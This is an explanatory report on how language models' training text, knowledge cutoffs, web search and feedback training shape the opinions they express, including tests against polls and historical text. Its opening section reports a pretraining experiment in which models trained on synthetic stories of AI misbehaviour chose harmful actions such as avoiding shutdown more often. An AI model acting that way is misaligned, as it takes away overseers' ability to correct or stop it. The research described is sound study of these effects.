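### An experiment that could settle the dispute

The direct test is to pretrain the same model on different text, give every version identical post-training, and compare the results. Itzhak and colleagues considered this design in 2025 but rejected it as too expensive. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) have since used it in *Alignment Pretraining* to study a different trait, whether a model acting as an AI assistant chooses harmful actions such as avoiding shutdown.

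Researchers pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 500 billion tokens. One corpus was ordinary web text, and another left out most discussion of AI. The other two added about 1% of synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one corpus and well in the other. Before post-training, the model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on examples of well-behaved AI. The difference persisted after identical post-training, with rates of 34% and 9% when the models were instructed to be helpful and harmless.

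The effect sometimes reversed after post-training. The model given extra stories of bad behaviour was the worst beforehand, at 51%, but afterwards it did better than the model trained on ordinary text. A base model's score can therefore be a poor guide to the chat model's.

To apply the design to countries, researchers could pretrain one model on a corpus that includes copied Chinese state media and another on the same corpus without it. They would then make two chat models from each base model, one post-trained on data based on an American developer's and the other on data based on a Chinese developer's. The four chat models' answers should group by corpus if the pretraining text determines their views, and by developer if post-training does. If the two base models score alike but their chat versions differ after the same post-training, the pretraining text must have left associations that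 the first test missed. The researchers would need to use writing tasks as well as forced choices, in both languages, and repeat the training to measure how much the results vary by chance.

Each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. They got most of the benefit from examples of good behavior by adding them only in the last tenth of base training, so a version that needs less computing could start from an existing model. But text seen late in training may have extra influence, as in the Llama experiment, so this approach could make the corpus seem more important than it is.

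## How old a model's knowledge really is

A model's reported cutoff is roughly the date of the newest text in its training data. Most of that data is older, often by years, so the cutoff is a poor guide to which year's facts or opinions the model will reproduce.

*LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026), an independent list checked in June 2026, gives a cutoff of 1 December 2025 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, January 2026 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and January 2025 for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026, about 16 months after its cutoff. Anthropic publishes two dates for each model, one for the training data as a whole and one for the period the model's knowledge covers best, while other developers usually publish only one.

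### Matching a model to versions of Wikipedia

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, estimated effective cutoffs using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a passage. If the passage has N tokens and the model gives the whole of it probability p, then

perplexity = (1 / p)^(1/N)

Lower perplexity means the wording is closer to what the model learned. Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a phrase probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8. Their product is 0.04, and the perplexity is the cube root of its inverse, 25, which is about 2.9. If an editor replaces the second token with one that has a probability of only 0.01, and the other two probabilities stay the same, perplexity rises to about 6.3.

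The researchers took about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited pages and collected a monthly version of each from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version and averaged the results by month, leaving out the most extreme 5%. They treated the month with the lowest average as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. The low point is often broad, so the cutoff is better read as a period than as an exact month.

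Models trained on the Pile had their lowest perplexity on Wikipedia text from around March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that corpus. RedPajama's training data included a copy from March 2023, but the model best matched Wikipedia as it was in mid-2019.

### Old pages in new crawls

To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched the training data for copies of the same pages. They counted a document as a copy if changing at most 20% of its characters would turn it into some version of the page, and assigned it to the month whose version it matched best. Over 80% of the Wikipedia copies in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023.

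New web crawls contain a lot of old text. A site that copied an encyclopedia article in 2017 may still display it, and a crawler that visits in 2023 will save the 2017 wording. FalconRW's training data excluded wikipedia.org, but the model still matched the Wikipedia of about January 2020 because other sites had copied its pages.

Programs that remove duplicates also miss many near-copies, such as versions of an article that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. Old versions have had years to spread, so a corpus may contain many copies of them but only one of the official 2023 text.

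A comparison of two sets of Pythia models supports this explanation. The Pile includes three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020 by design. When developers trained Pythia on a version of the Pile without the extra copies, the sharp low point at March 2020 disappeared and the best match moved to an earlier date. Developers can evidently make a model's knowledge more current by repeating the latest version of a source, as well as by collecting newer text.

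The researchers could check their explanation only where the training data were public. Marone says in Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) that they tried the same methods on some closed models but could not verify the results.

### Several dates for one model

The mismatch persists in some newer models. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) repeated the Wikipedia test on Llama 3.1 8B. The model's training data run to December 2023, but it best matched Wikipedia from May 2019. The Wikipedia versions in the test end in April 2023, so it could not have returned the true date, but that explains only eight months of the gap.

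A test based on verb tense compares how likely a base model is to continue a phrase such as "In 2021 there" with a past-tense verb and with a present or future one. The model's implied current year is the first year for which present and future verbs are more likely. Across 13 base models, the implied year was off by an average of 10 months, compared with 2.7 years for the Wikipedia test. A model can therefore use verbs as if it were 2022 but be best at predicting the 2019 wording of Wikipedia.

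Other researchers date a model's knowledge by asking it questions. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) used 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 2, and a statistical program searched for dates when the average score fell abruptly. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead used US economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions, excluding figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value.

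The tests give very different dates for the Llama 3 family, although Meta reports the same cutoff for both models in this table.

| Test | Model | Date found |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia wording | Llama 3.1 8B | May 2019 |
| Economic and financial facts | Llama 3.3 70B | Second quarter of 2021 |
| News events | Llama 3.3 70B | Drops in February and September 2023 |
| Verb tense, with months added | Llama 3.1 8B | April 2023 |
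| Reported cutoff | Both | December 2023 |

Some of the spread comes from differences between the tests and the sizes of the models. The two results for Llama 3.3 70B are about two years apart, probably because a major news event appears on far more pages than one month's exchange rate. Not every model shows this gap. On the same financial questions, GPT-5's knowledge ended in the third quarter of 2024, which matches OpenAI's reported date of September 2024.

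Asking a model for its own cutoff is unreliable. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave September 2021, but its reported cutoff is July 2024, and Pęzik and colleagues detected a drop in September 2023. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that OLMo 2 learned to state the year consistently only from the example conversations in post-training. The base model's answers varied, averaging between 2011 and 2016.

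### An opinion that rises two points a year

Wikipedia editors replace outdated facts, but people rarely go back and rewrite old posts when they change their minds.

Suppose that 50% of the public supported a policy in 2016 and that support has risen by two points a year since. It reached 66% in 2024 and 70% in 2026. A model's training text covers 2016 to 2024, with an equal amount from each year. Support in the text is then

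(50 + 52 + 54 + 56 + 58 + 60 + 62 + 64 + 66) / 9 = 58%

If public support rises two points a year and the average training text dates from 2020, a base model that reproduced the average view in that text would be 8 points below public support at its 2024 cutoff and 12 points below it in 2026. Knowing the cutoff alone would not be enough to correct the answer, because the size of the error depends on the average age of the text.

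The example assumes that each year's writing matches that year's public opinion, that the model gives every text equal weight, and that the question contains no hint of a date. It also assumes that support kept rising at the same rate after 2024. Most of these assumptions won't hold for real corpora. If the amount of text grew by 20% a year, support in the corpus would be about 60%. If half of the text came from a referendum campaign in 2018 and the rest was spread evenly, support would be 56%. Using newer text in the last stage of pretraining might bring the model's answer closer to 66%.

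If support had been falling, the same model would have overstated that support. The age of the text would make little difference on a question where opinion hardly changes.

### Missing events, thin final months and views of the past

A model has no training text about events after its cutoff. *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* tested models on 363 COVID-19 treatment questions on which US guidelines changed between August 2021 and June 2023. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B, whose reported cutoffs are later than June 2023, scored over 90%. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, which have earlier cutoffs, did significantly worse. The newer models are also generally more capable, so the missing guidelines may not explain the whole difference. A court ruling or war after the cutoff can similarly change public opinion without affecting the model's answers.

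Training data contains less text about the last months before its cutoff because people keep writing about an event for years, in court reports, anniversary articles and histories. A corpus collected at the end of 2024 will have far less about that year than one collected in 2030.

Some results from *LLMLagBench* fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4, with a reported cutoff of January 2025, averaged 1.25 out of 2 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the first drop could mark the end of an initial training stage, with lighter updates after it. However, 12 of their 35 models, from nine developers, had their first drop in February 2023, and it seems unlikely that so many developers ended a stage in the same month. Web data that the developers have in common may include less news from after that date,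 or the questions about later events may be harder.

GPT-4o mini was among the 12, while the larger GPT-4o maintained its performance until its reported cutoff of October 2023. If news coverage did become thinner, the larger model may have needed fewer mentions to learn a fact. Smaller models might then have older knowledge than larger ones even when trained on the same corpus.

A model can also project present-day views onto the past. In the made-up example, a model that gave its average answer when asked about 2016 would put support at 58%, when it was really 50%. That average is also too low for the present. Including a date in the question can change the answer. But Underwood warned in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) that models may still bring modern assumptions and norms into historical settings, and that fine-tuning alone is unlikely to prevent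 this.

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 866 questions based on English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question specifies who is answering as well as when. One asks how an Indian nationalist historian in 1922 would describe the role of Thomas Macaulay, a British colonial official, in bringing Western education to India. The historian's own book gives Indians the credit, while a colonial report of 1882 credits Macaulay. A model that knew only what "people at the time" thought could easily give the report's view instead of the historian's.

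The researchers compared the probabilities that models gave to authentic answers and to false or anachronistic ones. On questions that called for a short written passage, Talkie 1930, a model trained only on historical text, gave the authentic answer the highest probability 25% of the time. A version of the same size trained on web text did so 14% of the time. The anachronistic answers could differ from the authentic ones in style as well as opinion, so modern views may explain only part of the gap. When the models wrote their own answers, commercial models did better than the historical ones, but none was fully convincing.

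Even a consistent error may have a cause other than projecting the present onto the past. *Who Warmed the Archives?* (2026) found that when six model families judged temperatures from historical descriptions, their errors shifted warmer as the texts became more recent. The models may have applied today's climate to the past, or they may have inferred roughly when each text was written and reasonably estimated the climate of the time.

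### What web search updates

Web search gives chatbots facts from after the cutoff, and the pages they cite are usually recent. In a sample of about 101,000 dated citations, *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a median age of 5.1 months for Claude and 8.0 months for ChatGPT. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) reports median ages of 18 days for the most time-sensitive questions and 101 days for the least. In the made-up example, an answer based on text eight months old would be 1.3 points behind public opinion instead of 12, if the people who wrote the cited pages were representative of the public.

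Web access helps only when the chatbot searches. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Navigating the Shift* that Claude 4.5 Sonnet, even with web access on, returned no links for most of their informational and shopping questions until they explicitly told it to search. Questions about social attitudes seldom mention a date, so a model may not treat them as needing current information.

Chatbots also tend to cite newer pages than a conventional search engine returns. For questions about consumer electronics, Chen and colleagues found that the median age of cited pages was 62 to 90 days across three AI services, compared with 130 days for Google's top results. For questions about cars, the median was 148 to 217 days for the AI services and 493 days for Google. The researchers could date only 44% of Google's car pages, so the true difference may be larger or smaller.

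The models may cite newer pages because those pages are more relevant, not because they are new. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of dates directly in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* Seven models from 2024 or earlier ranked 100 passages by relevance. The researchers then added invented dates, from 1926 for the top passage to 2025 for the bottom one, and had the models rank them again. The average date of the top ten moved later by 0.8 to 4.8 years, depending on the model and the set of questions.

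A complete reversal of the list would have made the top ten 90 years newer, so the dates had a modest effect. The test may also overstate that effect. The top ten started with the ten oldest dates, so bringing in any other passage would have made the average newer, even if the added text had only shuffled the ranking at random. A real preference for recent pages would help a chatbot follow a steady change in opinion, but could also lead it to give too much weight to the latest controversy.

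### Who chooses the sources, and what stays learned

Recent sources can still leave out much of the public. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) examined 287 answers that an Icelandic public information service produced using web search. About 57% of the references to news outlets matched to a national survey went to outlets with right-leaning audiences, although the population was close to the political centre. The service never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. An outlet's audience may lean further right than a particular article does, but the service's users received current information from an unrepresentative set of outlets.

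AI search may also cite less writing by ordinary people than Google does. For 300 questions about consumer electronics, Chen and colleagues classified 34% of Google's sources as social media or community sites, compared with 8% for GPT-4o and 1% for Claude. If this holds for social questions, AI search would reinforce the effect of quality filters that keep news and drop blogs.

What a model learned in training can also affect its answer after a search. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o web extracts and had it rank well-known products, such as family cars. On average, 16% of the names it ranked appeared in none of the extracts. For cars, Infiniti was missing from the evidence in 73% of cases and Toyota in 6%. Swapping two brands' names throughout the extracts moved products by an average of 2.6 places, hardly more than the 2.3 places caused by shuffling the extracts. Earlier research cited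 in *Polistemics* (2026) likewise found that models can favour evidence that agrees with what they learned in training.

Opinions seem easier to change than these rankings. In *MillStone*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) gave nine models human-written arguments on 107 disputed issues, from gun control to school uniforms, and asked them to choose a side. One-sided arguments changed the models' positions on many issues. Claude Opus 4 refused to take a position on gun control 83% of the time when it was given no arguments, but much less often after reading balanced arguments for both sides.

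A search that returns mostly one side's pages could therefore change a chatbot's position as well as its facts. But the models' existing positions were often strong. Without any arguments, the models chose the same side at least 95% of the time in 39% of the combinations of model and issue. For every model that took the full test, even one-sided arguments made no difference on some issues. Because the models had to choose between two fixed positions, the test also doesn't show whether new arguments changed the language they used to describe an issue. A chatbot could switch sides after a search and still describe the dispute in the language of its older training text.

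## Asking a model about events after its training data ends

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was trained on text published up to October 2019, so its training data contained nothing about COVID-19. *In Silico Sociology* (Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans, 2024) used the model to examine whether earlier political writing already pointed to how Americans would divide over the pandemic. Politicians have usually taken sides on a new issue by the time pollsters can ask about it, so surveys alone can't show what the public would have thought without the politicians' influence.

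### Liberals and conservatives from 2019

Each prompt began by describing the speaker as either "a strong conservative and a lifelong Republican" who had voted for Donald Trump or the liberal equivalent who had voted for Hillary Clinton. It then mentioned a pandemic caused by a new coronavirus, named a controversy such as mandatory face masks, and ended with an unfinished sentence such as "I believe this is a" for GPT-3 to complete. This was the original GPT-3, a base model, so no post-training had taught it to avoid political statements.

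The prompts covered 49 issues in 179 wordings. The model completed each wording 500 times as a liberal speaker and 500 times as a conservative one, for a total of 179,000 completions. A program scored each completion by which of two opposing phrases its meaning was closer to, such as "good idea" or "bad idea". A forecast counted as correct if the gap between the liberal and conservative scores ran in the same direction as in real surveys. The survey data came from a 2021 study of partisanship in the pandemic and from Gallup.

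GPT-3 got the direction right in 84% of cases. Random guessing would be right about half the time, and the researchers calculate that it would do this well less than once in a thousand tries. The same method had also matched known party differences on 35 of 37 questions about older issues, such as abortion and gun control.

The 49 issues overlap, though. A model that had learned only that liberals accept more government intervention to protect people would get most of them right, from mask mandates to business closures. Some of the statistical tests account for this overlap, but they can't show that GPT-3 used more than one broad association.

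Even that one association was not obvious in 2019. Kozlowski and colleagues cite psychological research linking conservatism to fear of death and contamination, and a 2014 poll in which Republicans worried more about Ebola than Democrats did. A forecaster who relied on that evidence would have expected conservatives to demand the stricter measures. The result supports the idea that opinion on new issues often follows existing divisions. It is weaker evidence that the public would have divided this way without politicians' influence, because the prompt described the pandemic as already a major political controversy.

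GPT-3's mistakes included predicting that conservatives would be more supportive than liberals of requiring proof of vaccination on planes and in restaurants, and more afraid of the virus. When the researchers had it explain the fear, the conservatives it simulated often described the virus as a foreign weapon, while some of the liberals it simulated were calm because they trusted the government and scientists. Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that such errors may mark points where history could have gone differently. They may also be ordinary prediction errors, and there is no way to test which explanation is right.

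### What a correct direction leaves out

Suppose that 80% of liberals and 40% of conservatives support a mask mandate. All three of these made-up forecasts would count as correct:

| Forecast | Liberals | Conservatives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real opinion | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| Exaggerated gap | 98% | 5% | 93 points |
| Almost no gap | 61% | 59% | 2 points |
| Level far too low | 30% | 10% | 20 points |

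If the two groups were the same size, the last forecast would put overall support at 20% when it was really 60%, so a popular policy would look unpopular. The GPT-3 study couldn't detect such errors because its scores measure similarity of meaning, not percentages of people.

The direction of the gap also doesn't show how opinion changes within a group. If conservative support fell from 60% in spring to 40% in autumn, a model whose training data ended in 2019 would give the same answer for both seasons. The study simulated only committed partisans, so it left out moderates and independents, whose opinions often decide the overall level of support.

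### Simulated answers against 1,500 real ones

Two reports from Verasight, an American polling company, did compare percentages. The first, *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025), used a June 2025 survey of 1,500 US adults. Morris put each respondent's age, gender, race, education, income, state, ideology and party into a persona prompt and had several OpenAI models answer the survey's questions in that role.

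The best of them, GPT-4o mini, came fairly close on Donald Trump's job approval. It put approval at 39%, compared with 42% among real respondents, and disapproval at 60%, compared with 55%. Its average error across all the answer options was about 4 points, compared with 23 for the worst model. Errors were larger within racial and age groups. The first report gives an average of 8 points, and the second restates it as more than 10. For example, 70% of real Black respondents disapproved of Trump, compared with 85% of simulated Black respondents.

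Morris then asked about an "Abundance Agenda" proposal to limit cities' power to restrict house building, a subject the model should have known little about.

| Answer | Real respondents | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Limit local zoning rules | 28% | 59% |
| Keep them unchanged | 43% | 41% |
| Don't know | 29% | 0% |

The model reversed the result. It never selected "don't know," which explains only part of the error. Among real respondents who gave an opinion, 39% wanted to limit the rules, still 20 points below the simulated figure.

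The model may have done well on the approval question and badly on the zoning question because party largely determines what Americans think of a president, whereas zoning divides people within both parties. That would also explain GPT-3's success with the pandemic, which soon split Americans along party lines. Missing text is a less likely explanation, because the approval question was also about events after the model's training data ended. Trump's second term began in January 2025. (Morris gives the model's cutoff as September 2024, which can't be right, because OpenAI had released GPT-4o mini that July.) The explanation based on party is still a guess, since Morris tested only one new policy, and arguments about zoning are much older than the Abundance Agenda.

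In the second report, *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2025) tried to improve the results. They used GPT-5, told it to reason through each trait, and also told it whether the person had voted in 2024 and what he or she thought of Trump's tariffs. The model was still off by 11.3 points on whether to deport most undocumented immigrants or offer them legal status. It came within 1 point on voting intentions for Congress, but the set-up that did best on that question did worst on presidential approval. A researcher who checked a model against an election result could therefore choose the wrong set-up for other questions.

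Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in finding that models can't replace them. Its reports include the prompts, which at least lets other pollsters repeat the tests.

### When the model already knows the outcome

Repeating the GPT-3 study with a current chatbot would prove very little, because the chatbot was trained on years of reporting on who wore masks and who refused vaccines. It could get every gap right without showing that anyone could have predicted those gaps in 2019. This problem is called leakage because the answers have leaked into the training data.

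Leakage makes a model look like a better forecaster than it is. Suppose a model remembers the outcomes of a share *k* of the test questions and gets a share *a* of the others right by genuine prediction. Then

apparent accuracy = k + (1 − k) × a

If a model has memorized half the outcomes and predicts the rest with 60% accuracy, it scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 80%. On events that haven't happened yet, it would score 60%.

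The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore whatever it learned after a certain date. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three kinds of question. The first was about facts that had changed, such as who was US president in 2022. The second was about the meanings of words. With a 2010 cutoff, for example, the definition of "TikTok" should be the sound of a clock. The third was about events that a later shock had altered. With a 2018 cutoff, the answer to when the Tokyo Olympics would take place should be 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 came after the cutoff.

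Three ordinary chat models succeeded on 82.5% of the facts and 70.0% of the word meanings, but on only 19.2% of the altered events. The instruction worked much better when the question was directly about what the model had been told to forget. The table shows results from one of the two prompts for two of these models and for two reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

| Model | Changed facts | Word meanings | Altered events |
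|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.6% | 57.8% | 15.2% |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 74.6% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 84.1% | 66.7% | 72.3% |
| OpenAI o3 (reasoning) | 89.9% | 56.8% | 47.8% |

The reasoning models did far better on altered events, but even the best failed more than a quarter of the time. Questions about altered events are the closest to what a social scientist would ask. A study of how 2019 voters would react to a lockdown needs a model that ignores everything the pandemic changed, including people's trust in health agencies and the meaning of a face mask.

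Better prompts help somewhat. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had models first restate their pretended cutoff and then recall a relevant fact with its date. On a selection of the altered-event questions, this raised GPT-4o's rate of correct answers from 50.5% to 66.4%. Telling it to think step by step lowered the rate to 25.1%, perhaps because the intermediate steps brought up later events. So telling an ordinary model to reason doesn't give it the advantage that reasoning models have.

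Asai and colleagues also asked Llama 3.3 70B whether 900 historical events had occurred, while telling it that its knowledge ended in the year of the event or up to nine years earlier. The model failed 28% of the time with the basic instruction and about 10% with the best prompt. Because the correct answer was always "no", a model that denied everything would have scored 100%, and the failure rate on a more varied test could be higher.

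### Naming a year

Researchers who want a model to estimate past opinions often just put a year in the question. Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ChronoCulture* with 10,360 pairs of results from two international survey programmes. Each pair covered the same question in the same country in two different years between 1985 and 2022. Six models estimated what percentage of people had chosen each answer in each year.

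Canadian attitudes to abortion changed markedly between 1999 and 2022, but Llama 3.3 70B gave similar estimates for both years. This was typical. In 80% to 87% of pairs where opinion had shifted at least moderately, both of a model's estimates were closer to one year's real results than to the other's. Models usually got the direction of the larger shifts right but underestimated their size. The researchers could judge direction only where a model's two estimates differed.

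Naming the year in a question, rather than giving no date, improved 20% to 44% of estimates, depending on the model, and worsened a similar share. On average, it helped only when opinion had changed a lot and the question named the earlier year. The models also did much worse on some subjects than on others. On questions about democracy, they estimated both years accurately in 71% of pairs where opinion had been stable, but in only 17% where it had shifted strongly.

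Most of these surveys took place before the models' cutoffs, so the training data may well have included reports of the results. A model can evidently have learned from text about a change in opinion and still date the change to the wrong year.

### Forecasting the General Social Survey

The General Social Survey has asked Americans many of the same questions since 1972, which makes it a useful test of forecasts. In *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, Ghenis (2026) gave a version of GPT-3.5 the survey's results up to 2010 and had it predict 16 results for 2024. The table shows five of them.

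| Percentage who … | 2010 | Predicted for 2024 | Actual in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour legal marijuana | 48% | 60% | 68% |
| Accept abortion for any reason | 44% | 46% | 60% |
| Say too little is spent on racial issues | 34% | 37% | 51% |
| Say most people can be trusted | 33% | 31% | 25% |
| Oppose the death penalty | 32% | 30% | 40% |

The model's average error was 6.4 points, compared with 9.2 for repeating the 2010 figure. Fifteen of the 16 measures changed, and the model got the direction right for all of them except the death penalty. As in the pandemic study, it predicted the direction of change better than the size. For example, support for abortion rose by 16 points, and the model predicted a rise of 2.

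The model's training text ran to September 2021, so this was not really a 14-year forecast. Leakage from that text may have helped with some questions, but apparently not all. The 2018 survey had already found that 56% of respondents thought too little was spent on racial issues, yet the model predicted 37% for 2024.

A cleaner test used GPT-4o, whose reported cutoff of October 2023 came before the 2024 survey. Acceptance of same-sex relations had risen from 13% in 1990 to 62% in 2021. The model predicted 69% for 2024, with a range of 66% to 72%, but the survey found 55%. Some of the fall may come from the survey's move from face-to-face interviews to the web rather than a change in opinion. Still, a model that mostly extends a trend will miss reversals, which are often what interest researchers most.

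Training on survey answers works better for filling gaps in the record. *AI-Augmented Surveys* (Kim and Lee, 2023) combined a language model's representation of each question with representations of each respondent and year, learned from General Social Survey answers between 1972 and 2021. The system estimated opinion well for years when the survey had left a question out, and could trace the rise in support for same-sex marriage before the survey asked about it regularly. It did only modestly well on questions the survey had never asked. Morris quotes a version of the study in which about 12% of the estimates for those questions fell within a 3-point margin.

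The system learns about a year from that year's answers to other questions, so it can estimate a missing answer from 1994, but a future year would have no answers to learn from. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) gives more reason for optimism. It reports that models fine-tuned on a large collection of poll results also predicted survey waves and topics left out of the fine-tuning data. But those predictions would count as forecasts only if the waves were newer than the text used to train the underlying model.

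### Models trained only on old text

Leaving later text out of training avoids the need to make a model ignore it. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918, lists several model families built this way. ChronoGPT has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024, and Ranke-4B has versions with training data ending between 1913 and 1946. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of older text and built a test of 2,344 events to check both its knowledge and whether its answers reflect anything from after its cutoff.

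Such checks are necessary because modern knowledge can enter the training data in unexpected ways. Talkie, a model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930, depends on scans of printed pages. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) reports that Talkie's developers avoided the newest AI tools for reading scans, which can insert present-day facts into old documents.

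The drawback of keeping out later text is that much less old text is available. In the test of historical writing described in the previous section, Underwood and colleagues scored freely written passages on a scale where genuine historical passages average 90. The chat version of Talkie scored 33, ahead of GPT-4o's 26 but far behind the 72 of GPT-5.6, which was trained on modern text. The stronger commercial models tended instead to exaggerate the past, for instance by making female characters too pious.

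When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the wrong historical setting for each question in that test, its score for written passages fell from 68 to 54. This is consistent with the finding that naming a year hardly helps, because those settings often described the writer as well as the date, and writing one plausible passage is easier than estimating how many people held each view.

Talkie's training text stops at 1930 but covers at least a century, so the model also doesn't represent 1930 in particular. When asked for a passage from a particular date, it wrote prose that seemed on average about 13 years too recent. The larger problem is that, as Underwood and colleagues point out, published writing mostly reflects the experience of elites, so even a perfect model of it would not represent people picked at random from the streets of 1850. There are no opinion polls from that time to correct the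 skew.

People may still take such a model's answers as evidence about the past. Yakura and colleagues had 240 participants talk with either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict its moral judgements. Those who used Talkie became less inclined to think that people used to be more moral. The researchers state that talking to the model doesn't establish what people believed in 1930. Talkie could have changed participants' minds just as much if it had misrepresented those beliefs.

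### Matching the dates

Before using a model to study a period, researchers need to check the date of its newest training text and its effective cutoff. To test a prediction, they need a model that cannot search the web and whose newest text, from any stage of training, is older than the outcome. They can start with the reported cutoff, but questions about later events can show whether the training data included anything newer. To describe opinion in a given period, most of the relevant text should come from that period, so the effective cutoff matters more.

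GPT-3 met the first condition for the pandemic. It met the second less clearly, because its simulated "2019" liberals and conservatives drew on writing from many earlier years. It could suggest how Americans might divide over masks, but a researcher who wanted to know how many supported a mandate in 2021 would need a survey from that year.

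## Comparing model answers with opinion polls

Pollsters know how people answer thousands of questions about guns, marriage and the economy, so researchers can ask a language model the same questions and measure how far its answers differ from people's. Santurkar and colleagues established this method in 2023 with OpinionQA, a collection of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Pew records each respondent's age, income, religion, party and other traits, so the researchers could also calculate how 60 groups of Americans had answered.

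The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Each prompt gave a question, a list of lettered options and the word "Answer:". The researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to each letter as the next token, rather than having it write a reply. They set aside the option to refuse and scaled the other probabilities to add up to 100%. If a model assigned "A" a probability of 40%, they compared that with the percentage of people who had chosen A.

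### The alignment score

Poll options usually run in order, for example from "a great deal" to "not at all". If everyone chose "a great deal", a model that chose "a fair amount" would be closer to the public than one that chose "not at all". Santurkar and colleagues therefore used the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one set of answers into the other. Moving 10% of the answers by one option adds 0.1 to the distance, and moving them by two options adds 0.2. With N options the distance can't exceed N − 1, so

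alignment = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

The score for a whole survey is the average over its questions, and 1 is a perfect match.

Suppose people divide 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 over four ordered options, while a model gives them 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The distance is the sum of the gaps between the running totals after the first, second and third options:

People: 0.4, 0.7, 0.9

Model: 0.1, 0.3, 0.6

Distance: 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.0

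Alignment: 1 − 1.0 / 3 = 0.67

A hypothetical model whose answers are the reverse of public opinion still scores 0.67, which seems fairly high. The table compares it with other hypothetical models scored against the same public.

| Model's answers | Distance | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Even split, 25% each | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Public opinion reversed | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Always the most popular option | 1.0 | 0.67 |
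| Always the least popular option | 2.0 | 0.33 |

The model that splits its answers evenly, whatever the question, does best. A model that always gives the public's most common answer does no better than the one whose answers are the reverse of the public's.

### Which Americans the models matched

Santurkar and colleagues found that all 60 groups were closer in opinion to the US public as a whole than any of the nine models was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

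The table gives some of the scores for davinci, an OpenAI base model, and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 0.795 | 0.700 |
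| Aged 65 or over | 0.770 | 0.698 |
| Never married | 0.795 | 0.699 |
| Widowed | 0.777 | 0.694 |

The base model, davinci, was closest to moderates and people on low incomes, and the feedback-trained model, text-davinci-003, was closest to liberals and people on high incomes. Text-davinci-003 scored lower than davinci for every group in the table, including liberals, so the change was not a move towards liberals, although it is often described as one. The score fell least for liberals and most for the very conservative. Comparing the two models does not isolate the effect of feedback training, because OpenAI built text-davinci-003 from a different base model.

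The paper singles out people over 65 and widowed people as groups that all the models reflected poorly, but the gaps are small. Davinci scored 0.025 lower for people over 65 than for the youngest adults, which on a four-option question equals moving 7.5% of the answers by one option. For text-davinci-003 the difference was only 0.002, so it scored low for older people mostly because it scored low for everyone.

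Santurkar and colleagues also had the models answer 500 contentious questions as members of 22 groups. They described each group in three ways and kept whichever description worked best for each question. Most models improved, but by a similar amount for every group, so the gaps between groups remained. AI21's J1-Grande, for instance, still scored 0.866 for Protestants and 0.799 for atheists. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), a more recent test on Pew data, found an even weaker response. Replacing the whole demographic identity in the prompt moved the answers by less than 2% of their error.

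### How raters' opinions could enter a model

OpenAI's feedback-trained models best matched the opinions of groups that resembled the people OpenAI had hired to rate answers. A rater who favours gun control may find an argument for it more sensible than an equally well-written argument against it. Training on such judgements would pass that preference on to the model.

This process can exaggerate the raters' views. Suppose a base model supports a policy half the time, and 65% of raters prefer the supportive answer to the opposing one, which is odds of 1.86 to 1. If training fully succeeds, then

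new odds = old odds × (raters' odds)^(1/β)

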